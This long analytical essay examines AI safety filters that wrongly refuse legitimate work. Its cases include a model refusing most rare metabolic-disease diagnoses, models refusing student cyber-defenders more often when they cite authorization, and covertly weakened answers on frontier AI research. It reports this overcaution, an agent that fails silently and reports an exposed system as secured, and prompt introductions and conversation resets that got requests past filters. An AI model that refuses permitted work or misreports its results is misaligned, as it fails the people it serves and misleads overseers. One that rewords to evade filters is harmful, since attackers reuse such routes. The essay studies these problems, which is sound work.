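The answered HMS cases were nearly all autoimmune and rheumatic diseases that begin in adulthood, such as lupus. The RAMEDIS cases were nearly all severe inherited metabolic disorders that appear in childhood. A rheumatologist who tried the plain prompt had about an even chance of getting an answer, while a pediatrician with a metabolic case had almost no chance.

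The difference between these two doctors is the patient's disease, which neither can change. A pediatrician could delete the symptoms that set off the filter, if anyone knew which they were, but the question would then no longer describe the patient accurately. The pattern has exceptions. The LIRICAL set contains three cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and Fable 5 answered two of them but not the third. Small differences between the symptom lists may explain the different outcomes, or they may be due to chance.

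Okonkwo and colleagues tested other explanations and may have dismissed one too quickly. Some of the symptom lists include a code for death in infancy or childhood or some other reference to mortality. Under the original prompt, the refusal rate was 100% for the 621 cases with such a code and 98.6% for the 501 without, a difference they considered too small to matter. But all seven cases that were not refused lacked the code, which would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. The code may simply be more common in metabolic disease, and seven cases are too few to separate the two effects. Either way, the code is part of the patient's case, so rewording the prompt would not remove it.

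### Asking for the fallback

For a developer, turning on the fallback would have been much more effective than rewording. Opus 4.8 answered all 1,122 RareBench cases and listed the correct diagnosis among its ten suggestions 57% of the time. The fallback would therefore have produced an answer in every case, as long as the developer included the setting in every request. Bricken and colleagues point out that a "retry" button often builds its own request and can leave the setting out.

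Opus 4.8, the weaker model, does about as well as Fable 5 on licensing-exam questions. On the specialist image questions, Fable 5 scored 80% on those it answered, and Opus 4.8 scored 62%. A doctor who chose Fable 5 for its higher accuracy on image questions would lose that advantage when Opus 4.8 answered as the fallback.

### The August revision

In early August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology filter, which is trained using a written set of rules about what to catch and what to let through. The company calls these rules a constitution. Anthropic rewrote them to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter on new examples produced from them. It then checked that the new version would still generally catch dangerous and dual-use research.

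The old filter had a wide safety margin, so it also caught requests that were almost certainly harmless but resembled dangerous ones. The new filter has a narrower margin, and in Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The change was meant to benefit most the people asking about symptoms or lab results, students, and doctors with clinical questions. A homework app would probably have seen a larger drop than a tool for drug researchers, whose requests mostly still triggered the filter.

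Anthropic later described the improvement differently. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, the 85% refers only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old filter caught 1,000 biology requests, 900 harmless and 100 dual-use, and the new one still catches all 100 dual-use requests. If total fallbacks fell by 85%, the new filter still catches 50 harmless requests. If fallbacks on harmless requests fell by 85%, it still catches 135. Either would be a great improvement, but in the second case nearly three times as many harmless requests still trigger a fallback.

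Anthropic changed the filter itself, so the student with the giraffe question and others with similar questions didn't have to find a better wording. This is fairer than relying on rewording, which helps only people who think to try it, and only on subjects where it works. But users had to wait for Anthropic to make the change. The US government had forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, and people who used it for medical questions after its return waited another five weeks for the revision, which came too late to help a student with an exam in July.

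Users may have had some influence as a group, but a single doctor could not make Anthropic retrain its filter. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to find false positives. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the overblocking had become a running joke.

### What stayed closed

The filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which now went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It defended the restriction with examples of useful work that looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic parts of snake venom.

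Choosing a different Claude model does not help a researcher much. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions without any fallback, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. But Fable's filter already sends such questions to Opus 5, so selecting it directly avoids an interruption without improving the quality of the answer.

The arrangement has lasted through two new versions. Fable 5.1 still sent life-science research to the Opus models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic presented the strong biology filter as the reason it could offer Fable to everyone. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that many biology queries will go to a less capable model. Researchers whose work this hinders can apply to a verification program.

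Rewording a refused request can now cost money. In June, developers paid nothing for a request that the filter stopped before any output. Anthropic now charges for such requests when the biology filter stops them, to discourage large-scale probing of its filters. It justifies the charge by citing the low number of false positives it had measured as of September. At Fable 5.1's standard price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), a 400-token symptom list costs less than half a cent per failed attempt. A 200,000-token file of patient records costs $2 per attempt, or less if the system has stored it from an earlier request.

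## Cyber defenders who stated their authorization

Okonkwo and colleagues reworded their rare-disease prompts by removing context. They never tried adding any, though many people would first try explaining why they need the answer. Explaining helped the warehouse officer in the worked example, but evidence from real systems is less encouraging. In a study of people defending computer networks, AI models refused more often when the person mentioned being authorized to do the work. The study has serious weaknesses, but tests on newer systems have not shown that stating a purpose reliably helps either.

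### Prompts from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student "blue teams" protect live computer systems from professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, 6.6%.

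The models most often refused requests for some of the work that matters most during an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak settings before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software, but none about analyzing logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

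Some students said in their prompts that they were on a blue team or taking part in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of those prompts and 11.6% of the others. Among prompts that contained attack vocabulary, the models refused 50.0% of those that mentioned a blue team or competition and 28.7% of those that didn't. When the researchers had a language model remove the mention from the prompts but keep the technical request, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

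Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. Mentioning authorization may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive. Or models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make false ones to trick models into breaking their rules.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The comparison between 21.8% and 11.6% is observational. Students chose when to mention their authorization, and they probably did so more often when a request already sounded dangerous. For example, a student has more reason to explain a request for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network than a request for help reading a log file.

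The study also defined authorization loosely. A program searched the prompts for phrases, which ranged from clear ones like "authorized" to vague ones like "our network" or "defender". "Defender" is also part of the name of Windows' built-in antivirus software, so a question about that software's settings could have counted as a claim of authorization.

The published percentages imply that about 5% of the prompts, or roughly 120, contained any of these phrases. The 50.0% refusal rate seems to come from five refusals in ten prompts, compared with 31 in 108. If mentioning authorization made no difference, chance would still produce a rate that high about 15% of the time.

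The rewriting experiment is better evidence, because it compares the same tasks with and without the mention. But the researchers apparently rewrote only prompts that a model had already refused, so the number of refusals could only fall. About ten prompts went from refused to answered, and some of them might have been answered on a second try without any change. In the paper's example, a student wanted the password tool for "a cybersecurity competition try-out", to train "our cyber athletes". The rewritten version, which Llama answered, still stated a harmless purpose, since the tool was for "a cybersecurity challenge", to "enhance our skills".

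The study also used text patterns to identify refusals, so it would count a helpful answer as a refusal if the answer warned that a tool "could be used for" attacks. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found refusals in 35%, compared with 50% using the patterns. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds. That does not quite follow, because their agreement figures imply that the patterns missed about five real refusals as well as wrongly flagging about 35 of the 200 responses. Applying both error rates to all 2,390 prompts still gives an overall refusal rate of about 12%. The comparisons between groups are less reliable than the overall rate, because answers about sensitive tasks are the most likely to contain warnings.

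### Newer models and their filters

The competition study measured refusals by the models themselves. Its rates are out of date, partly because most refusals now come from separate filters. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 tasks built around security flaws. For the seven closed models, which users can't download, filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the cases in which the model did not help.

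Each task had three separate requests: analyze a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit (a working attack). The researchers treated analysis and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and the other proofs of concept and all exploits as risky. For 50 of the tasks, they also tried adding one of four introductions to the request. One described a penetration test, in which a client hires someone to attack its own systems, and mentioned "written authorization". The others mentioned a university assignment, work on a company's security team, and a test of the model's abilities.

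The introductions made little difference to three of the five models that received them. These included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which hardly ever refused anyway, and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose filter had blocked every request for a proof of concept or an exploit in the full benchmark. Of the other two models, one refused more often after an introduction and the other refused less often.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 36 protein-design prompts, but the claim came from the operator, the business that builds a product on an AI company's model. In its standing instructions to the model, the operator vouched for the user as a "credentialed biomedical researcher" doing approved work. The table shows the results that changed in the security test and the results for both Claude models in the biology test.

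| Model | Requests | Stopped without the claim | Stopped with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safe security requests | 46.6% | 49.3–63.0%, depending on the introduction |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Risky security requests | 54.5% | 20.8–50.6%, depending on the introduction |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Protein design | 97.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Protein design | 80.6% | 87.2% |

Saebo and colleagues ran each request once, so the smallest changes could easily be chance. For Opus 5.5, the number of safe requests that got help fell from 39 of 73 to 37 with one introduction and to 27 with another, and the larger drop is less likely to be chance. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the number of risky requests stopped fell from 42 of 77 to as few as 16, depending on the introduction. An honest penetration tester could have used the introduction with the largest drop to get work done, but an attacker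 could have copied it. The newer GPT-6.1 Terra stopped all requests for proofs of concept and exploits in the full benchmark, so this approach may no longer work.

The increases for the two Claude models in the biology test are also uncertain. The largest was for Sonnet 4.6, where the share of harmless prompts that were stopped rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. It comes from only 12 prompts, each sent five times, and the confidence intervals overlap, although the paper's text states that they do not. There is better evidence that the operator's words never reached whatever made the decision. When the operator instead told the model to refuse whenever in doubt, Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing almost no prompts to refusing 86.7% of them, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at exactly 80.6%. Most of the Claude refusals came from Anthropic's filter, and Weidener and colleagues conclude that it judges the subject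 of the request before the model can consider the context.

A model can also refuse a request after it has understood the user's explanation. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked recent models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or wrongly applied, such as a housing policy that discriminated against families. The models discussed the user's reason in 57.5% of cases but refused 75.4% of the requests. The cases were invented and outside cybersecurity, but they suggest that better comprehension alone would not stop models from refusing users who explain their purpose.

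### What an unverifiable claim reveals

A company that ignores a stated purpose may have a good reason, because anyone can type the same sentence. Bayes' rule shows how much the sentence should change its estimate of the risk. Let p be the share of requests that are malicious, a the share of malicious requests that include the claim, and b the share of legitimate requests that include it. Among requests with the claim, the share that are malicious is

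ap / [ap + b(1 − p)].

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious. If malicious and legitimate users make the claim equally often, a equals b, and the chance that a request is malicious stays at 1 in 1,000. If 90% of malicious users and 30% of legitimate users make it, the chance rises to

0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.999) ≈ 0.003,

or about 3 in 1,000. In that case, stating an authorization is mildly suspicious, and a model that refuses more often after hearing it is not being irrational. But 997 of every 1,000 people who make the claim are still legitimate. A threefold increase in a tiny risk should change the decision only for requests that were already close to the limit.

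A claim of authorization could be stronger evidence of malice if legitimate users rarely made it. In the competition, where everyone was legitimate, about 5% of prompts contained one of the phrases. Even if every malicious user included one, its presence would raise the chance that a user was malicious from 0.1% to only about 2%.

The claim could also be evidence that a user is legitimate. If 60% of legitimate users made it and only 30% of malicious ones did, the chance that a user who made it was malicious would fall to about 1 in 2,000. This would not last, because attackers would learn to copy any sentence that reliably got past the filter. OpenAI (2025) raised the same problem in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI barred the model from writing political persuasion tailored to a particular person, even for users who asked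 it to change their own minds, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) conclude that the decision to refuse a request should depend on its technical content. They found that three leading models refused one prompt and complied with another that asked for identical actions, because the opening words differed. They propose judging a request by how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the task takes, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it.

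This is a good argument against trusting reassuring statements, but a weaker one against trusting incriminating ones. Suppose about 1 in 1,000 requests is malicious, 1% of malicious users announce a criminal purpose, and only 1 in 100,000 legitimate requests sounds like such an announcement. A request that contains one then has about a 50% chance of being malicious. People have little reason to confess falsely, so it makes sense for a model to take a confession more seriously than a claim of authorization.

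A framework based on content has a clear drawback for users because the content is usually a goal feature, so a defender who needs a working proof of concept cannot change it. In Saebo and colleagues' full benchmark, GPT-6 Astra stopped only five of 430 requests to analyze a flaw but every request for a proof of concept. A defender who only needs to understand the flaw can ask for an analysis, but one who has to show that a patch works may not be able to get help by rewording the request.

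### Context that is harder to fake

Anyone can claim to be authorized, but some supporting context is harder to invent. A defender might supply the report of the flaw, the test system's settings and the monitoring rule that the demonstration is supposed to trigger. If 30% of legitimate users but only 10% of malicious ones could provide a matching set of such material, having it would lower the chance that a user is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Attackers can also use AI to fabricate documents, so the system should give more weight to details it can check against the actual files than to a long story.

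Consistency over time might also help. Campbell and colleagues recommend that developers judge a user's intent from longer stretches of conversation. OpenAI has moved in this direction. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform that understanding, though a separate filter may not take any of this into account.

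In a small test of longer context, Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra carry its analysis of a flaw into the later requests for a proof of concept and an exploit. Over 50 tasks, the total number of requests stopped fell only from 44 to 41. The filter stopped 35 instead of 43, but the model itself refused six instead of one. The earlier work may have made the filter less likely to stop a request and the model more likely to refuse one, although a single run can't establish that.

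An operator's statement could be more credible than a user's because an operator has a business relationship to lose. But in the biology test, any developer with an account could have written the endorsement. It would be more credible if the AI company knew who the operator was and could hold it responsible for false statements. Identity checks can similarly make a user's own claim verifiable.

### Agents that cannot ask for help

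A person who gets a refusal can try again, ask a colleague or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues note that an autonomous agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps without supervision, may have none of these options. Developers often state in an agent's instructions that it is authorized to analyze threats, and statements of this kind may have made refusals more common in the study. If the agent fails silently, it may report that it has secured a system that is still exposed.

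Refusals also add up over a series of steps. If refusals are independent, then at the competition study's rates, an agent that had to analyze malicious software and then harden the affected system would get through both steps without being refused only 37% of the time. An agent could also lose a lot of work if it is stopped late. In Saebo and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra had used about 367,000 tokens on average when it was stopped.

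Many agents write their own requests and could reword blocked ones. But a company may not want an agent that keeps rewording a request until a filter lets it through, since an attacker's agent would do the same. It would be safer for the agent to report the block and hand the task to a person, but a defender under attack may not have time for that.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defense. Hugging Face was able to continue its defense by switching to open-weight models, which it could run on its own machines, but switching to another tool is not recourse.

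## Explanations that name a true reason but do not help

A family with a low enough income applies for public housing in the United States, but its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars the family under federal rules. An explanation of the denial generated by the language model Gemma-4-12B cites the asset limit and the correct regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, but the agency rejects it again because it still owns the home.

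The family is invented, but the model did write the explanation for the study *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. Arunkumar V had 20 language models write 141,750 explanations of denials by seven rule systems covering access control and US public benefits. The study did not test AI safety filters, but its logic may apply to them because several filters can check the same request and a blocked user often has only a short message to act on.

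### When an explanation gives recourse

An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to only the facts it cites would reverse the decision while leaving the goal features the same.

In this theory, a reason is a smallest set of facts that forces the denial whatever the other facts are. The housing case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. Write Δ for the facts that the explanation cites and the person may change, and leave the goal features out of each reason R. As long as the goal alone does not force the denial, the explanation gives recourse exactly when

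Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R.

Changing the cited facts can reverse a denial if and only if they include at least one fact from every reason for it. Arunkumar V calls this Proposition 1 and presents it as a known result from logic, restated with the goal held fixed. If the explanation omits every fact in a reason, those facts stay unchanged and still force the denial. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would reverse the denial, the remaining facts must be enough to force it, so they contain a whole reason that the explanation omitted.

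Gemma's explanation cites only the assets, so it misses {home}. An explanation that cited both facts would have given the family recourse.

One reason can be enough when the reasons share a fact. Suppose a software project lets maintainers edit any bug report and lets helpers edit reports that are still open. A newcomer who is neither a maintainer nor a helper tries to edit a closed report. The denial has two reasons:

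- {not a maintainer, not a helper}
- {not a maintainer, report closed}

An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would solve the problem. Either reason, given in full, meets this standard, because both include "not a maintainer" and becoming a maintainer would solve the problem. But the reader may choose a different change that doesn't work. A newcomer who reads the first reason might become a helper instead, and the project would still block the edit because the report is closed.

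### How often one reason is enough

Two of the seven systems are sample policies written in the access-control language Cedar. Two are rule sets for Gatekeeper, which screens changes to computer clusters. The other three are the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Arunkumar V reduced each system to five to ten features, few enough for a program to check every possible combination.

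In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of denials with two or more correct reasons had no single reason that was enough to give the person recourse. The exception was a Cedar policy modeled on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the reasons share a fact about the person's role, much as in the bug-report example.

This result depends on the user's goal. One of the Gatekeeper rule sets restricts programs with special privileges but exempts updates. Every denial therefore depends partly on the request not being an update, and changing it to an update would technically reverse the denial. That is useless to someone who wants to start a new program. When the goal is held fixed, no single reason is enough to reverse the denial.

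Denials under the benefit rules often had more than one reason. Under the simplified food-assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations that led to a denial had at least two. That count treats every combination as equally likely, so it does not show how many real applicants are denied for more than one reason.

Even a complete explanation would not have helped some applicants. In 45% to 86% of the multi-reason benefit denials, depending on the program, facts that the applicant could not change, such as citizenship, were enough to force the denial. An explanation of such a fixed prediction would be most useful if it made clear that the applicant could not change the result. The study did not measure whether the models' explanations did this.

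### Why checks of correctness miss the problem

Gemma's housing explanation would pass most quality checks, because everything in it is true. Arunkumar V measured how well such checks separate useful explanations from useless ones, scoring each check by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one. Ties count as half, and random guessing scores 50%.

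Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one reason for a multi-reason denial, 37% gave no recourse. Checking whether the explanation named a true reason scored 49% on denials with several reasons, compared with 93% on small open models' explanations of single-reason denials, where the true reason is all the person needs.

Language-model judges helped only when they were asked the right question. Three judges rated whether the explanations were correct and gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of them, but those ratings scored only 56% to 62% at identifying the useful ones. When asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 97% and the weakest scored 67%.

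These figures depend on another language model, which read each explanation and listed the facts it cited. The author labeled 200 explanations by hand, and those labels matched the model's results on recourse in 95% of cases.

### Stronger models and better prompts

Five leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92% to 99% of multi-reason denials, compared with 23% to 70% for the 11 smallest open models. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. The table shows how often explanations gave recourse as the number of reasons grew.

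| Reasons for the denial | Facts to change, on average | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 denials, but the decline appears in every group. When a denial had four or more reasons, even the leading models left about one person in six without recourse.

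The most effective simple fix was to add a sentence asking for every rule that caused the denial. It helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The leading models gained at most five points. The small models' explanations also grew longer, and most of those models cited more facts unrelated to the denial.

Asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change barely changed the results for the three small models that received this prompt. It seems that a model that has identified only one reason will give advice about only that reason. Supplying all the reasons, computed directly from the rules, worked best and brought the same three models to an average of 95%.

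### What happens when someone follows the advice

Arunkumar V also applied the changes that each explanation proposed and ran the decision again. Three small models, asked to say exactly what would need to change, proposed something usable in 81% to 86% of their explanations, but the proposed changes got the request approved in only 17% to 21% of cases. Even when an explanation was recourse-valid, its advice worked only about 60% of the time.

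Thirteen models, including two of the leading ones, also wrote explanations addressed to the person who made the request. Depending on the model, 37% to 95% of these explanations were recourse-valid, but only 8% to 56% contained advice that worked as written. The strongest models' results in the table therefore overstate how often an applicant who followed the advice would succeed.

No people took part in these tests. In a separate test, six language models stood in for readers. When they were given only one of several reasons, 1% to 4% of trials ended with a set of changes that would have worked, compared with 11% to 96% when they were given all the reasons. People might do better, for example by asking whether anything else was wrong, but they would first have to suspect another problem.

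### Several filters on one request

Extending this to safety filters is an inference. The premise that multiple checks run at once is well supported, since Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers simultaneously, each looking for a specific kind of harm. It is less clear how often more than one would stop the same request.

An analyst's request for help with a piece of malicious software could trigger a filter through its wording, code the analyst pasted earlier, what a correct answer would contain, or flags on the account. If all four apply and each is enough to block the request, a message that names only one gives the analyst no recourse, because the request will stay blocked until all four change.

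A single filter that adds up a score works differently. Under filter A, the warehouse officer needed any two of three changes: rewording the request, stating its purpose or verifying the account. The block therefore had three reasons, each a pair of facts such as {sensitive wording, no stated purpose}. A message that named one whole pair would be enough, because each of the other pairs shares a fact with it and fixing both facts would remove all three reasons. If the message mentioned only the sensitive wording, the officer could reword the request and still be blocked.

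The system most like an AI safeguard in Arunkumar V's study was an invented gate with eight rules about what an AI agent may do with its tools. When the gate blocked a request for several reasons, fixing only one of them left the request blocked 70% of the time. This rate is lower than in most of the other systems because the gate's reasons overlap more. However, the gate applies written rules, unlike a filter that has learned from examples.

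### Blocks caused by earlier conversation

Users have run into one of these hidden triggers. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had begun blocking security researchers' work on exploits and software flaws. If anything earlier in a session counted as a violation, even a simple follow-up could fail, and the researchers had to start over. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several old sessions and got the same error each time.

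In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a user building a work scheduler for an assembly line complained that the last message to be blocked was "hello!". The reply explained that Anthropic's filter looks at the whole conversation and the project's code. An unofficial help page, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, describes the same problem in a wave of reports from June, when "hi" and routine code edits failed once a session had been flagged. It says that rewording is pointless and advises readers to find out where the system keeps the flag. These are users' accounts, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm what set off each block.

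Anthropic's instructions support the general explanation. After a block, developers must reset the conversation by removing or rewording the message that caused it or by clearing the history. Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset will lead to more blocks. If the developer has turned on fallback to a weaker model, Anthropic says the system can send later messages in the conversation straight to that model for about an hour after it takes over.

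In the terms of Proposition 1, a user who rewords "hello!" changes a fact that is not part of any reason for the block. To locate the trigger, the user can send a harmless message in the old conversation and again in a new one with no files attached. If it is blocked only in the old conversation, the trigger is probably in the history. If it is blocked in both, the cause may be stored memory or the account, and further rewording is unlikely to help.

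Starting a new conversation does not always solve the problem. A programmer working on a scheduling app loses only some time, but a malware analyst has to paste in the same code because the question is about it, so the filter will probably block the new conversation too.

The same error message can also call for different actions, since retrying is sensible after a chance error but a bad idea in a flagged conversation. In July, Cursor's staff told another user, in *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, that a blocked request for a word list was a false positive. They recommended trying again because such blocks often disappear on the second attempt.

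### What a useful block message would contain

Block messages have improved since 2025, when Anthropic told developers that a block came with no explanation. Anthropic now returns a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence like "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." When these fields are filled in, the user learns what subject the filter reacted to, but not whether the trigger was in the latest message, an old file or the model's answer. OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* is less specific because it lists possible reasons for blocks in general.

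Anthropic gives developers better guidance that they can act on for its filter against extracting the model's private reasoning. It lists the kinds of instruction that usually trigger the filter, warns that they can sit in a tool's description as well as in the prompt, and suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page similarly lists what approved users should check if they are still blocked: whether an administrator has given them access, whether they are in the right workspace, and whether their work falls within their level of approval. Any of these could explain the block, so listing them together helps.

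A good message would list every trigger the company knows about, or at least mention that there is more than one. It would also show where each trigger is and make clear what the user can and cannot change. For the malware analyst, it might read: "Two checks stopped this request. One reacted to the code in your third message and the other to recent activity on your account. Removing the code will not be enough." The company could test any suggested change against the filter before showing it to the user. However, such detail also helps people who are probing the filter.

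A chatbot that gets no feedback from the filter will struggle to give users useful recourse. When Gemma-4-31B could read the rules behind a denial, it gave recourse in 97% of Arunkumar V's multi-reason cases. Without the rules, it did so in 58%, and in only 15% of the public-housing cases.

User satisfaction is also a poor test of such messages. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated different ways of handling sensitive requests. Vague answers with no mention of withheld information cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But users who get such an answer may not realize there is anything to fix.

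Sometimes the company will not know all the reasons. If a filter stops a request before the model writes anything, there is no answer to check. A user who fixes the request may then have the answer blocked for a reason the company could not have predicted when it sent the first message. The company could still warn in that message that the answer will be checked separately.

### Filters that have no short list of reasons

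A rule system has a limited number of conditions, so a program can work out every reason for a denial. A filter trained on examples may combine thousands of small signals from the text into one score. Proposition 1 still holds for any such filter that treats the same input the same way, but the list of reasons could be far too long to compute or read. There are more than 10¹²⁰ ways to choose which words to delete from a 400-word request.

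*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used three methods to look for the words behind wrongful refusals by older Llama models. Rewording the prompts, or telling the model to ignore those words, then got more harmless prompts answered, although it could also weaken protection against harmful ones. These were the models' own refusals, so the methods may not work as well on a separate filter. A common way to find trigger words is to delete a word and see what changes, but this misses both words when either is enough to cause a block, because deleting only one changes nothing.

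A company could give a coarser answer by treating each message, file and stored memory as a single unit. A conversation with 12 such parts has 4,096 combinations, few enough for an automated filter to check them all, and testing only the most likely ones would take far fewer runs. The user might never learn what in a file triggered the filter, but would know that the request goes through without that file.

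## Weaker answers given without clear notice

If a company deliberately weakens an answer without saying so, the user may never learn of the decision, whereas the family in the housing example at least knew that the agency had turned it down. Anthropic weakened some answers this way for a few days in June 2026, after it released Fable 5. That February, at least one user of OpenAI's Codex had found an older model answering in place of the one they had chosen, and only a log entry showed the switch.

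### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it named three subjects that would trigger a fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). It promised to tell users each time. A fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models, appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. In the original passage, quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would give less effective help with this work and that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since rewritten the passage.

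Anthropic's examples were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or applying a small set of specially trained weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this kind of interference caused repeated reasoning failures in early prototypes. Before launch, Anthropic fixed the apparent distress that came with these failures. A user who saw such failures would probably have thought the model was confused.

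Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The limits could still have affected those organizations heavily. If they accounted for nearly all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, Fable 5 would have weakened at least 30% of the answers it gave them. If they each sent ten times the average, the share could have been as low as 3%.

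### What a bad answer reveals

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) described the problem as a small developer sees it. Ready trained a custom search-ranking model for a travel app, and ordinary software companies now do a lot of work that only AI labs did five years ago. When Claude Fable gave a poor answer about such a component, Ready could not tell whether it was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect.

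A poor answer is some evidence of a hidden limit, but how much depends on a number the user doesn't have. Let w be the share of a user's requests that the company weakens, u the chance that a weakened answer is noticeably poor, and v the chance that a normal answer is. The chance that a given poor answer was weakened is

wu / [wu + (1 − w)v].

Suppose half of weakened answers are poor, compared with a tenth of normal ones. For a user with the average w of 0.03%, the chance that a poor answer was weakened is about 0.15%, so it makes sense to blame the model or the prompt. For a developer with a w of 30%, the chance is 68%. Anthropic gave examples of the restricted work but no clear boundary, so a developer in Ready's position had no good way to tell which figure applied.

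The developer would also have trouble finding a way around the limit. After a block, they can see whether a rewording gets an answer. But if Fable 5 normally solved 60% of a set of tasks and the weakened version solved 40%, the developer would need roughly 100 attempts with each of two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A wording the developer could try might restore the full answer, but few people would run 200 tests to find it.

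### The objections

AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, because they notified users when they triggered. But the hidden limits misled users, and Lambert asked why Anthropic had not built a visible filter for AI research too.

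The complaint was partly about money. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, and a customer who got a weakened answer would have paid the full Fable price. When Anthropic openly falls back to an Opus model, it charges Opus rates.

Weakened answers could also get into published work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics worried about academic research. A researcher might report that a training method failed when the real cause was bad code from a limited model, or publish a test that understated what Fable 5 could do. Visible fallbacks can be counted. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8, which gives readers an explanation for why Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, scored 88.0%. An outside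 researcher could not have accounted for the hidden limits in this way.

Other critics opposed the restriction whether or not it was visible. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

### The case for silence

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting the work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also affect companies willing to break those terms.

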